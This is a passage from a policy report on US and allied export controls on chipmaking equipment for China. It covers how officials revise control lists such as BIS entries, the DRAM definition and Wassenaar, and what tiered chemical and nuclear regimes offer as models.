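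These gaps are not urgent in China's case because its best fabs are still at about 7 nanometres, and the end-use rule already covers unlisted American machines bound for them. A method that made AI chips without a huge factory would be much more serious. In *The Closing Window*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper, Barnett (2026) considers this unlikely in the near term because new chipmaking processes have taken decades to mature.

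### China learns to make the item

Chinese toolmakers sell almost entirely at home, so their share of the world market is much smaller than their share in China. The table gives both for 2025, the latest full year. The world shares come from *Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*, by Hanna Dohmen and Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The first set of shares in China comes from Yole Group. The last column gives estimates from the Chinese analysis firm Ijiwei, as reported by Tom's Hardware.

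| Type of machine | Share of world sales | Share in China, Yole Group | Share in China, Ijiwei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polishing | 12.6% | Over 30%, including thinning | – |
| Etching and cleaning | 10.2% | Over 30% | 50–60% for etching at older nodes |
| Deposition | 9.8% | Over 30% | 20–30% |
| Ion implantation | – | About 12% | – |
| Measurement and inspection | – | About 12% | – |
| Lithography | 0.2% | – | Below 5% |

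A different Tom's Hardware article puts the domestic share of lithography at about 18%, which is hard to believe as a share of spending. If China bought a quarter of the world's lithography equipment and its own toolmakers supplied 18% of that, they would have 4.5% of world sales, more than twenty times the figure in the table. The 18% may include simpler machines for packaging, where Chinese lithography companies do most of their business.

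Estimates of the Chinese-made share of all equipment also differ, at about 23% and 35% for 2025. 이 (2026), in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, explains that the lower figure is a share of Chinese companies' spending on new equipment that year, while the higher one is a share of installed machines. Chinese machines are probably cheaper on average, since so few of them are scanners.

Sales figures have more basic weaknesses as a guide to what belongs on a list. CSET warned in its 2025 analysis that market share lags behind innovation and cannot show whether a company has a specific capability. The figures also leave out machines a company builds for its own use, as Huawei may be doing. Broad categories hide large differences. In 2024, Chinese companies had 7% of the deposition market but less than 1% of the market for atomic layer deposition, the kind advanced chips depend on most.

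The Chinese government unofficially expects at least half the equipment in chipmakers' new production lines to be domestic, according to Tom's Hardware, and memory maker YMTC's third Wuhan fab has passed that mark. *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* (Li, 2026) reports that YMTC is aiming for 70% but still depends on foreign machines for advanced NAND. Chinese toolmakers are growing quickly because of this push for domestic equipment. Nine of the ten listed companies increased revenue by 13.9–49.1% in the first half of 2026, but their gross margins mostly did not improve, according to *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* (Hsiao, 2026).

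Industry announcements can overstate progress. *How Washington Can Save its Semiconductor Controls on China* (Noon, 2024) cites a claim by the head of a leading Chinese toolmaker that domestic machines could replace 80% of imported equipment by the end of 2024. At that point, about a quarter of the machines in Chinese fabs were domestic.

#### Chinese scanners: prototypes and production

A prototype shows that a machine can print a pattern. To replace imported scanners, such machines also have to run all day, keep overlay error low and be made in useful numbers. China's immersion and EUV programmes are at very different stages.

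In December 2025, CNAS described an immersion scanner from the start-up Yuliangsheng that SMIC was testing. By July 2026, a state-backed company, Shanghai Aishengna, had begun producing immersion scanners for delivery that year, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). The company planned about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT as the first customers, James (2026) reported in *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*.

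*China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes this as "limited commercial deployment", which fits the numbers better than mass production, as news reports called it. ASML sold China 90 immersion scanners in 2024 alone, but Huawei's 2026 target for AI chips requires only ten to thirty. If the 25 Chinese machines performed as well as ASML's, they could meet most or all of that need. Their performance is the main unknown, because no figures for their overlay or yield are public.

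Forecasts for Chinese immersion scanners vary widely. A month before the July reports, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected commercial-scale production in China in the mid-2030s, according to *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). Twenty machines a year may not count as commercial scale, so the forecast is not strictly wrong, but its date looks too late. James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, gives 2038 as the date for a viable domestic scanner that can make 7-nanometre chips. James adds that Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for immersion resist. A fab with Chinese scanners would still need Japanese chemicals, so resist would matter more on a denial list as scanners mattered less.

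The older Chinese company SMEE has also shown new lithography machines. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reports the company's claim that more than 90% of the key components in its wafer scanners are domestic and that the scanners are moving into volume production. Using mostly domestic components makes a machine harder to block through controls on parts, but it does not show that the machine can print advanced chips.

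Chinese EUV scanners are much further off. Reuters reported a working Chinese prototype in December 2025, but CNAS relayed that it would not be commercially viable until 2030 at the earliest and added that China has a record of overstating such breakthroughs. EUV scanners therefore still pass the test of being hard to replace, while the case for immersion scanners needs checking every year.

### Whether controls speed up substitution

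If a ban leads China to develop its own version of a machine sooner, the list entry for that machine also goes out of date sooner. Two reports from the think tank CSIS disagree about how much this happens. Reinsch and colleagues argue that the US controls "turbocharged" China's efforts to replace American machines, while Allen argues that China decided to replace them long before the controls.

| | Reinsch and colleagues | Allen |
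|---|---|---|
| Domestic share of equipment in China | 21% in 2022 and 40% in 2023; 47% of tenders in January–August 2023 | 9.6% of spending in 2023, or 15% by another estimate |
| Growth of Chinese toolmakers | Revenue of the ten largest rose 39% in the first half of 2023 | Research spending by eight listed companies grew very fast before and after the controls, and slightly less fast after 2021 |
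| American toolmakers | Several told CSIS that they had quickly lost share in China to other foreign suppliers | The three largest increased their revenue faster in China than elsewhere every year from 2016 to 2024 |
| Funding | Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, two American toolmakers | RAND, a research organisation |

The figures for 2023 cannot all measure the same thing. Tenders leave out privately negotiated purchases, and counting them gives a cheap cleaning machine as much weight as a scanner. Later estimates put the domestic share of installed machines at 25% in 2024, so the 40% for 2023 is almost certainly too high to be comparable. The apparent doubling in a single year is therefore weak evidence that the controls caused a surge.

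Allen's historical evidence is strong. In September 2015, a Chinese government roadmap set targets for producing immersion scanners domestically before 2025 and EUV scanners before 2030. The toolmaker Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, the year before the broad US controls. China also came to dominate solar cell manufacturing equipment, which the United States never restricted. Allen infers that the difficulty of the technology explains China's progress better than export controls do. Lithography fits this explanation well, since it faces some of the strictest controls and has improved the least.

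But controls can still speed up a plan that predates them, and some of Allen's own evidence suggests this. YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology in 2019, with more than 800 people from the company and its suppliers working on it full time. No significant US controls applied to YMTC then. It was reacting to the 2018 sanctions on ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, and feared more would follow. Allen accepts that the controls made Chinese companies want domestic machines more, but stresses that they also cut Chinese toolmakers off from American parts and expertise.

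Newer figures partly support both sides. According to CSET, China's share of the world deposition market rose by about one percentage point a year from 2019 to 2024, then by 2.4 points in 2025. Its share of the polishing machine market jumped from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023, just after the first broad controls. In 2025 Chinese companies gained share in several kinds of wafer-processing machine but lost it in every major category of assembly, testing and packaging equipment, where controls are generally lighter. This is what one would expect if controls push Chinese fabs towards domestic suppliers. But Chinese companies also gained 24 points in testers for simple chips between 2019 and 2024, reaching 69% of the world market, and export controls are unlikely to have caused that gain.

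The controls have probably increased sales of Chinese machines for older chips, where adequate substitutes existed and a fab could switch without losing much. There is much less evidence that they have sped up Chinese development of the machines that are hardest to build. IAPS finds that equipment controls have significantly set back China's production of AI chips. Both effects can be real, because using a Chinese etching machine on a 28-nanometre line does nothing to relieve a shortage of HBM.

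### Buying before a rule takes effect

A company that expects a ban can buy early. According to Allen, US officials have said since 2022 that they would update the equipment controls every year, so Chinese fabs knew that more restrictions were likely. Allied governments gave even clearer warnings. The Dutch government announced its controls on the better immersion scanners in March 2023, and they took effect that September.

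Chinese companies spent $38 billion with the five leading allied toolmakers in 2024, up 66% from 2022, according to House Select Committee on the CCP figures cited by CNAS. Neither the committee nor CNAS estimates how much of this was stockpiling. The 66% rise implies spending of about $23 billion in 2022, so the increase was about $15 billion. Stockpiling could account for roughly that much at most, unless ordinary demand would otherwise have fallen. But China was also building many fabs for older chips, which would have added to ordinary demand. If ordinary demand had grown by 15% a year, it would have reached about $30 billion in 2024, leaving about $8 billion, or a fifth of the total, for stockpiling.

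Chinese chipmakers certainly did some early buying. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM International both expected them to buy less soon, because they were struggling to "digest" what they had already bought. Allen takes this to mean that many machines had not yet been installed. In August 2024 a Lam Research executive described "inventory stocking" by Chinese customers. China's share of ASML's sales has since fallen from more than a third in 2024 to about 16% in the first half of 2026, according to The Straits Times. A buying spree would lead to such a fall, but strong demand from AI chipmakers elsewhere would also have reduced China's share.

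In *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* (2024), Welch and Schneider suggested that stockpiling might already have made the December 2024 rules partly obsolete. Stockpiling is a bigger problem for machines than for materials, because photoresist expires within about a year, while an etching machine can work for decades.

### When less computing is enough

The definition of an advanced-node chip is based on the assumption that only advanced factories matter for AI. That becomes less true as researchers find ways to reach the same capability with less computation. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

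If dangerous capabilities come to need less computation, chips from older factories could be enough to produce them. Google's first AI chip, the TPU of 2015, was made on a 28-nanometre process with planar transistors, which falls outside the advanced-node definition. It performed 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and Nvidia's H100 performs about 20 times as many. If the computation needed for a dangerous capability fell threefold each year, the reduction would offset that difference in less than three years. A 60-fold annual reduction would offset it in about nine months. This comparison overstates what the older factory could contribute, because Google's chip could run models but not train them, and a large number of weak chips is harder to connect and supply with data.

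Koopmanschap and Barten examine how far the required amount of computing can fall before each part of an AI agreement stops working. They expect controls on chip factories to keep working for the coming years, since a factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build in secret today. As the requirement falls, a smaller and simpler factory would be enough, and controls that cover only frontier production would miss it. To compensate, they suggest tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips.

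They also argue that another part of the agreement, the search for hidden data centres, would fail first. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and has cooling equipment that satellites can recognise. At 1,000 chips, the cooling looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. A training run that needs 10,000 H100s today would need only 100 in about four years if the requirement fell threefold each year, or in just over a year if it fell 60-fold each year. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million existing AI chips would remain unaccounted for even after thorough tracing, so somebody who needs 100 chips would look for them among those before building a fab.

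The 10,000-chip limit comes from a single analysis of public satellite images, and intelligence agencies may do better, as noted in the analysis. The order of events is still convincing, because even a simple fab is far larger than a container. Extending a register to older fabs would therefore be worthwhile mainly if inspectors could also find the chips that already exist.

Falling requirements matter less for a denial list meant to keep China behind, because American companies benefit from better methods too and can use their extra computing power to go further. China could reach today's capabilities with older machines but would not necessarily catch up. Staying ahead does not help a government that wants to prevent a particular capability anywhere, such as help with designing a biological weapon. That government would have to control equipment for ever older chips, at a rising cost to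 makers of cars and appliances. Barnett expects limits on computing to become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card is ever enough.

### Items that stay listed too long

An entry can also be too strict for current conditions. Export officials use the term foreign availability when the restricted country can get an item of comparable quality from outside the United States, in large enough quantities to make the US control ineffective. A few Chinese prototypes or a much worse machine would not qualify.

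In February 2015, after a petition from the toolmakers' trade association, BIS found that China had its own supply of comparable anisotropic plasma etching machines and removed the control on them. In 2023 it began listing etching machines again, but with narrower descriptions of what they do. The ordinary form of an item can be widely available while the advanced form is scarce, which is a reason to remove or rewrite single paragraphs of the list instead of whole classes of machine.

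The most likely candidates today are ordinary machines for stripping photoresist. Ijiwei estimates that Chinese suppliers have more than 80% of their home market for these machines. In 2024, Chinese-owned companies tied with Japanese ones for the largest share of the world market. A US licence requirement on such a machine would mostly move sales from American companies to Chinese ones. Atomic layer deposition is very different, because Chinese companies still had almost none of the world market for those machines in 2024.

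Reinsch and colleagues cite a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study of what export controls cost American suppliers. After new controls, the affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6%, and their shares lost 2.5% more than the market would explain. They also became more likely to drop Chinese customers whom the controls did not target. Companies outside the United States that sold to the restricted Chinese buyers earned more. These figures cover both useful and outdated controls, so they don't show what an outdated entry costs. But the exporter loses the sale in either case, and with an outdated entry the government gets almost nothing in return. The lost revenue would also have paid for research, and American engineers no longer see what Chinese fabs can do.

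Exporters benefit from a finding that an item is widely available, so officials cannot rely on their word alone. The location of the other suppliers also matters. If the only one is in Japan, the United States can ask Japan to adopt the same control, but negotiation will not help if a Chinese company makes a good alternative. A needless control is easier to correct than a missing one, because a government can lift a control but cannot recall an etching machine that it allowed a Chinese fab to buy. Even after a needless control is lifted, though, some of the exporter's customers will not come back.

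## How governments amend their lists

In the United States, BIS can rewrite a list entry and put it into force within weeks, often before companies have seen the text. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement keep the main international list and can change it only if all of them, including Russia, agree.

### The US procedure

An amendment usually starts with signs that an entry covers too little or too much. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that BIS looks for these signs in open-source reporting, public comments and industry analysis. BIS staff draft new wording, and the Departments of Defense, Energy and State review it. BIS then usually publishes an interim final rule, which becomes law before BIS takes public comments on it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows BIS to skip the notice that most US agencies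 must give before making a rule.

Buyers therefore get little time to stock up. The December 2024 rule took effect on the day of its release, and exporters had until 31 December to comply with the new equipment entries. But mistakes also become law before outsiders can point them out, so corrections are common. In February 2025, for example, BIS corrected a rule that was four weeks old.

Public comments can change the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received 43 comments on the equipment provisions of its October 2022 rule and answered them a year later under 63 headings. One commenter pointed out that the rule covered machines that deposit cobalt by electroplating but not by electroless plating, which does a similar job without an electric current. BIS then added electroless plating. Few industry comments are likely to widen a control like this, because most come from companies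 that want to sell more.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has been slower to deal with later comments. In December 2024, it was still reviewing comments on its October 2023 and April 2024 rules while changing some of the same provisions again.

| Published | What the rule added | What it corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 13 October 2022 | Entry 3B090 for advanced machines; licence requirements for items and American help going to advanced Chinese fabs | – |
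| 25 October 2023 | More machines; the same controls for Macau and other arms-embargoed countries; a definition of "advanced-node" | Moved 3B090 into 3B001 and 3B002; rewrote the tungsten and cobalt paragraphs |
| 4 April 2024 | A paragraph on goods that pass through intermediate stages before reaching a Chinese toolmaker | Errors and unclear wording in the 2023 rules |
| 6 September 2024 | Worldwide licensing for a few items; entry 3B903 for electron microscopes that image chips | – |
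| 5 December 2024 | Entries 3B993 and 3B994; two foreign direct product rules; high-bandwidth memory | Replaced the DRAM test; folded April's paragraph into clearer wording |
| 16 January 2025 | Products that upgrade DUV scanners; parts for machines in 3B993 and 3B994 | Widened the new DRAM test |

The US last substantively updated its equipment controls in January 2025. That rule added equipment entries and extended the strictest controls on foreign-made tools from 16 named companies to any factory that the seller knows makes advanced logic or DRAM in the restricted countries. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an article from a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, dates the last substantive update to December 2024, which is six weeks too early.

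The finding does hold for the second Trump administration, which took office four days later. Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes in the November 2026 rule covers data centres, AI chips and chip designers, but not manufacturing equipment. However, the administration has changed which buyers need licences, mostly without amending the control list.

### Letters to individual companies

BIS can also tell a company by letter that certain sales now need a licence. These "is-informed" letters bind only the companies that receive them, and BIS does not have to publish them. In 2022 it sent them to Nvidia and AMD about AI chips, and to Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research about tools for advanced Chinese fabs. The restrictions later became rules for everyone. The Trump administration has used such letters fairly often but has not always turned them into regulations, according to *US orders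 chip equipment companies to halt some shipments*, an April 2026 Reuters report in The Standard. BIS withdrew its May 2025 letters to chip-design software companies after six weeks, and they never became a rule.

The April 2026 letters concerned two factories of Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker. The website of its subsidiary Huali lists one of them, Fab 6, as a 28/22-nanometre factory. Reuters' sources said Huali was developing a 7-nanometre process there and planned to make a few thousand wafers a month with it by the end of 2026. The second factory, 8a, was apparently still under construction and was not listed on the website.

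The case shows why letters are useful. American toolmakers already needed a licence if they knew that a factory made advanced chips, but a supplier could cite Huali's own description of Fab 6 to argue that it didn't know. BIS can rule out that argument in a day by sending a letter. At least a handful of companies received one.

But toolmakers without a letter can keep selling and may pick up the lost orders. McGuire told Reuters that the restriction would have no effect unless it also covered shipments from American toolmakers' foreign subsidiaries. The January 2025 rule explicitly authorized BIS to notify companies that foreign-made items fall under US jurisdiction. But the items must already meet one of the foreign direct product rules, so a letter cannot restrict sales of a Japanese machine that none of those rules covers.

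Keeping the letters secret also makes it hard for other governments to copy the restrictions and prevents engineers outside BIS from checking the wording. Letters work best as a stopgap for a particular factory while BIS writes a rule. If no rule follows, the companies that received letters remain at a disadvantage.

### Rewriting the test for advanced DRAM

From October 2022, a DRAM factory counted as advanced if it used a process with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less. Half-pitch is half the distance between the centres of neighbouring printed lines, and it measures how finely a factory can print.

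A memory cell stores one bit, and most modern DRAM cells have an area of about six times the square of the half-pitch. At the old limit:

6 × 18² = 1,944 square nanometres, or about 0.0019 square micrometres

A factory can make memory cells smaller without printing finer lines. Chipmakers are developing an upright cell whose area is four times the square of the half-pitch, or 1,600 square nanometres at a half-pitch of 20 nanometres. The 2022 test allowed that half-pitch, so a factory making these cells would not count as advanced, even though it would pack memory more tightly than a factory making conventional cells at the 18-nanometre limit.

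Stacking was the other way to avoid the half-pitch test, because it raises memory density without changing the half-pitch. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that the 2022 definition did not cover high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

In December 2024 BIS therefore replaced half-pitch with limits on cell area and memory density. It took both limits from the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, an industry forecast that describes the expected features of an 18-nanometre process. BIS said it wanted to block future workarounds without changing what the controls currently cover.

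The limits proved too strict. According to BIS, the roadmap describes a theoretical model, and the chips that factories sell as 18-nanometre DRAM have larger cells, so some factories that BIS had meant to control fell outside the definition. In January BIS changed both limits and added a third, on the number of through-silicon vias, and DRAM that meets any one of the three falls within the definition.

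| Test | October 2022 | December 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-pitch | 18 nm or less | Removed | – |
| Cell area | – | Below 0.0019 µm² | Below 0.0026 µm² |
| Memory density | – | Above 0.288 Gb/mm² | Above 0.20 Gb/mm² |
| Through-silicon vias per die | – | – | More than 3,000 |
| A single 16-gigabit die counts on density if it is smaller than | – | 56 mm² | 80 mm² |

By the formula above, a cell of 0.0026 square micrometres corresponds to a half-pitch of about 21 nanometres, so the roadmap's figure differed from the factories' by about three nanometres. That difference was large enough to affect CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker. In early 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights measured a new 16-gigabit CXMT chip at about 67 square millimetres, or 0.24 gigabits per square millimetre. The December limit does not cover the chip, but the January limit does.

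BIS called the January change a technical correction, although it extended controls to whole factories that the December definition had left out. The change also corrected a note in the December text that used gigabytes to measure density when the limit was in gigabits. A byte is eight bits, so companies that followed the note would have calculated a density one-eighth of the correct figure.

BIS said only that it added the via count to catch every chip it had intended to cover. The count probably helps most with factories that make dies for HBM and send them elsewhere for stacking. Such a die has low density on its own, partly because the vias take up room, but a die with thousands of vias has few uses outside a stack.

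The narrower definition was in force for two months at most and probably did little harm. Anyone with measurements of real DRAM chips could have found the error in an afternoon, and TechInsights and its competitors sell such measurements. BIS would have lost little by showing the draft to a few specialists bound to secrecy.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement dates from 1996 and has 42 member countries, including the United States, Japan, South Korea and almost all of the EU. China and Taiwan are not members. The arrangement covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It is not a treaty, and each member decides for itself whether to grant an export licence.

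Governments amend the list once a year. They submit proposals early in the year, their technical experts debate the wording at meetings in Vienna, and a plenary meeting in December adopts the proposals that have unanimous support. Members then write the changes into their own law. For example, the December 2021 meeting agreed to control software for designing gate-all-around transistors, and BIS added this software to the US list in August 2022.

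Two months after that meeting, Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia is a founding member, so it can block any addition, and Western governments have been looking for ways around its veto ever since. The members still agree on minor changes, but Russia has little reason to help restrict technology that it wants to buy.

Several companies told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that it should have obtained the Wassenaar Arrangement's approval before acting in October 2022. BIS replied a year later that the matter was too urgent and that it was acting "pending adoption through the Wassenaar Arrangement". Adoption was unlikely because Russia is a member, and waiting for it would have meant having no new controls.

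Like-minded governments have instead begun to agree on entries with each other and add them to their national lists. The US rule of September 2024 rewards this with an exception for countries that have equivalent controls. These governments can act without a common secretariat or Russia's vote. For chipmaking equipment, the group can also be small, because three countries make nearly all of the most advanced machines.

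Parallel lists are harder to keep consistent than a single text because each government has its own legal language and timetable. A country outside the group may not learn of a new control until one of its companies loses an order.

### The Japanese, Dutch and EU lists

Japan's trade ministry, METI, amends its list by ministerial order and usually asks for comments first. It published its main proposal on chipmaking equipment on 31 March 2023, and the controls took effect on 23 July. Companies could point out mistakes before they became law, but buyers also had almost four months to place orders before the controls applied.

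In the Netherlands, the trade minister can add items by regulation. The European Commission updates the EU's common list through a delegated act, which becomes law unless the European Parliament or the member states object within a few months. Member states can also adopt their own national controls, and EU law lets other members apply them.

| In force | List | Main additions for chipmaking |
|---|---|---|
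| July 2023 | Japan | 23 types of machine, of which 11 are for deposition |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | The best immersion scanners; some deposition machines; EUV pellicles |
| September 2024 | Japan | Electron microscopes that image chips |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Immersion scanners with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nm |
| April 2025 | Netherlands | Some measurement and inspection machines |
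| November 2025 | EU | Some etching, deposition and lithography equipment; EUV pellicles and masks |

The European Commission had normally copied what Wassenaar and similar groups agreed, but its November 2025 update also included items that Russia had kept off the Wassenaar list. Until then, a machine that only the Netherlands controlled could have been exported freely from another EU country.

Under the October 2023 US rule, ASML had needed American permission to send this middle grade of scanner to some Chinese fabs. The second Dutch addition, in September 2024, returned that decision to the Dutch government. This suits ASML, which would rather deal with one licensing office than two.

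#### Where the lists still differ

Dutch and Japanese licence requirements apply to exports to most of the world, not just China, so the item descriptions alone give little indication of what China can buy. The Dutch government can require a licence for a scanner and then grant it. Two countries' lists may therefore match even when the countries differ in which licences they grant.

The larger gaps are in rules that do not depend on a list. One commenter told the Bureau of Industry and Security that the United States had barred its citizens from helping advanced Chinese fabs, but no ally had done the same. ChinaTalk reports that in 2026 the allies still let their citizens service machines at those fabs, even machines that ASML and Tokyo Electron could no longer sell to them. The allies also have no equivalent of the US rule that covers unlisted items bound for an advanced fab.

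US policy tolerates some of this. BIS justified its December 2024 exemptions for allied shipments on the grounds that the allied governments belong to groups such as Wassenaar and "have the authority to control key SME items of concern", meaning semiconductor manufacturing equipment. Those governments may still choose not to use that authority.

### Tiered lists for chemical and nuclear goods

Two older systems sort items into tiers, each with its own duties. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has three lists of chemicals, called schedules.

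| Schedule | Typical chemicals | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nerve agents and others with almost no peaceful use | A country may hold one tonne in total, for purposes such as research and protection |
| 2 | Chemicals with some commercial use | Plants declare production or use above limits that range from one kilogram to one tonne a year |
| 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene | Plants declare production above 30 tonnes a year; inspections start above 200 tonnes |

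Member states first changed the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention in November 2019, 22 years after it took effect. In March 2018, attackers had used a Novichok nerve agent, a type developed in the Soviet Union, against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these agents to Schedule 1, and Russia made a separate proposal. The members adopted versions of both proposals by consensus, and the changes took effect in June 2020.

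Novichok was still illegal during the delay because the convention bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, whether or not it is on a schedule. The schedules only determine what companies must declare and what inspectors check.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which formed after India's nuclear test of 1974, maintains two control lists that are not based on a treaty. It now has 48 member governments, including Russia and China. The first list covers reactors, enrichment plants and other items made especially for nuclear use. Members normally supply these only if the buyer's country has placed all its nuclear activities under international inspection. The group added the second list, which covers dual-use goods such as precise machine tools, in 1992, after inspectors found that Iraq had built much of its secret weapons programme with ordinary industrial machinery. The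 exporting government judges the risk of each sale of these dual-use goods.

The group also decides by consensus, but it has substantially revised its lists. Technical experts from the member governments reviewed both lists between 2010 and 2013 and agreed on 54 amendments. Russia and China took part, probably because they also prefer that other countries do not get nuclear weapons. No such common interest exists in denying China chipmaking tools, though one might exist for a register under an agreement that both the United States and China had signed.

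#### What a chip list could borrow

Quantity limits like those in the chemical schedules would help with photoresist and gases, which are hard to track bottle by bottle in a register. The rules could require fabs to declare their yearly use only if it exceeded what a small factory needs. Small users would have no paperwork, and inspectors would have fewer declarations to read.

A chip agreement could also copy the convention's general ban. The agreement would prohibit secret production of AI chips by any method and use the list only to decide what fabs have to report. A new kind of machine might then go undeclared for a few years, but using it for secret production would still be a violation.

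The nuclear group's two lists resemble the division between machines that only advanced fabs need and machines that every fab needs. The group also makes sales of items on its first list depend on inspection, which may be even more useful. In December 2024 BIS tried something similar on a very small scale with a licence exception for older tools. It covers certain listed fabs that do not currently make advanced chips, and only one company qualified at first. The seller must notify BIS 45 days before shipping, report the installation within 30 days and confirm every year that the equipment is not making advanced chips. This arrangement is weak because the seller does the checking and also profits from the sale.

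Chip control lists need revising more often than the chemical schedules, because a toolmaker may bring out a better machine every year or two, while a nerve agent is still the same molecule after 22 years. Any chip agreement would therefore need a quicker way to change its technical limits than its basic obligations.

### Ways to keep a list current

BIS reviewed its lists almost yearly from 2022 to 2024, although no law required it, and the practice ended with the change of administration. The MATCH Act would legally require a review. When reviews are regular, buyers who know the date can order ahead of it. A government can reduce this problem by collecting evidence on a fixed schedule and publishing changes without warning. It would still need the staff to do the work and the willingness to act on what they find.

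**Expert panels** could catch errors like the one in the DRAM test. BIS already has technical advisory committees, whose members come largely from industry. Toolmakers know best which parameters separate advanced machines from ordinary ones, but they lose sales when an entry covers more machines. The Nuclear Suppliers Group relies on government specialists, who have no sales to protect but may know less about current products. A chip panel could include engineers from research institutes and from chipmakers, who buy the machines and have less reason to protect a particular supplier.

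Expiry dates are meant to force a decision, because an entry would lapse unless someone renewed it. The US list already has a little-used class of temporary entries, numbered 0Y521, that last for one year unless BIS extends them or moves them elsewhere. But governments tend to extend deadlines. In 2023 BIS gave American and allied toolmakers a temporary licence so that they could find suppliers outside China for less sensitive parts. A year later it extended the licence to the end of 2026 to avoid disrupting supply. When its one-year suspension of the affiliates rule ran out in November 2026, BIS added two months.

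Letting controls expire is also riskier for a denial list than for most regulation. If officials miss a renewal deadline or use it as a bargaining chip, the control could lapse and China could buy machines that cannot be recovered. It would be safer to let only the exemptions expire, so that a missed deadline leaves the control in place.

A limit can instead change on dates set in advance. BIS presumes that an advanced logic chip from a contract manufacturer is a restricted AI chip, but evidence such as a low transistor count can rebut this. In January 2025 BIS set the ceiling at 30 billion transistors. For chips without HBM, it also scheduled increases to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029, as ordinary chips become more complex. The same approach could work for packaging machines, whose accuracy improves fairly steadily, but governments can't schedule changes that depend on when China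 masters a new machine.

#### Rules without a list

An end-use rule never goes out of date in the way that a list does, because it covers whatever an advanced fab wants to buy. Its weakness is that the seller has to know what the fab makes. Companies have repeatedly asked the Bureau of Industry and Security to name the fabs. It has named some, and in December 2024 it also described more of the warning signs that a seller must resolve before shipping:

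- A fab that supposedly makes older chips orders a machine designed for advanced ones.
- A distributor without a factory orders a tool that the supplier would normally install for its user.
- A new customer has the same senior engineers as a company on the Entity List.
- The buyer's building is physically connected to one where advanced production takes place.

These signs would make some evasion harder, but the Huali case shows how little evidence a seller may have. An ordinary order for a 28-nanometre line looks much the same whether or not the company is preparing a 7-nanometre process next door. End-use rules therefore need good intelligence on factories, and regular letters or notices to pass it to sellers.

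Defining an item by its function is a compromise between a precise list and a general rule. For example, BIS was concerned about products that could make an older immersion scanner print more accurately but were not "specially designed" parts of it, so its January 2025 rule listed anything designed or modified to improve the resolution or overlay of the DUV scanners it controls. The entry covers upgrade kits that nobody has invented yet. However, it is easier to dispute than a numerical limit, because a seller can claim that a product was meant to save energy and improved overlay only by accident. A measurable limit is preferable where one exists, with a functional definition to cover the ways around it.

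#### Industry's case for stable rules

Chip companies want rules that change less often and also bind their foreign competitors. In July 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association asked the US government to delay new restrictions until it had studied the effects of existing ones with industry and coordinated fully with allies. The association has an interest in fewer restrictions, but its argument has some merit. A toolmaker spends years developing a machine and cannot easily redesign it every year. A control that only American companies obey mostly shifts sales to foreign competitors.

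Companies want stable rules, but the limits have to change as technology does. Governments can still keep the procedure stable by reviewing the list regularly, publishing their criteria and giving reasons for each change. Companies also want multilateral rules, and an agreement among the few countries that make the machines would give them most of what they want. Requiring all 42 Wassenaar members to agree would in effect give Russia, which is a member, a veto.

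#### Staff and expertise

All these remedies need people who understand both chipmaking and export law, and BIS has been losing staff. *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a 2026 Bloomberg report in Transport Topics, puts staff turnover at nearly 20% and the fall in processed licences at about 25%. Exporters surveyed for CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* said reviews were taking longer and they could see less of what was happening to their applications. In July 2026, a letter released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) raised the staffing losses and slower rulemaking with BIS.

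In *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026), Representative Kamlager-Dove blamed the bottleneck on the administration's distrust of career staff. She is a Democrat criticising a Republican administration, but BIS's own account of its latest major rule suggests that the bureau had a smaller role. BIS (2026) said in announcing the November 2026 chip rule that it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, neither of which normally writes technical export rules.

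The problem has persisted despite increased funding. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that BIS's funding grew by $97 million between the 2013 and 2024 fiscal years, and recommended that BIS plan its long-term staffing to match its growing workload. The Commerce Department agreed, but told GAO in December 2025 that it did not plan to respond further. In May 2026 it had no progress to report.

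## The MATCH Act: a yearly review required by statute

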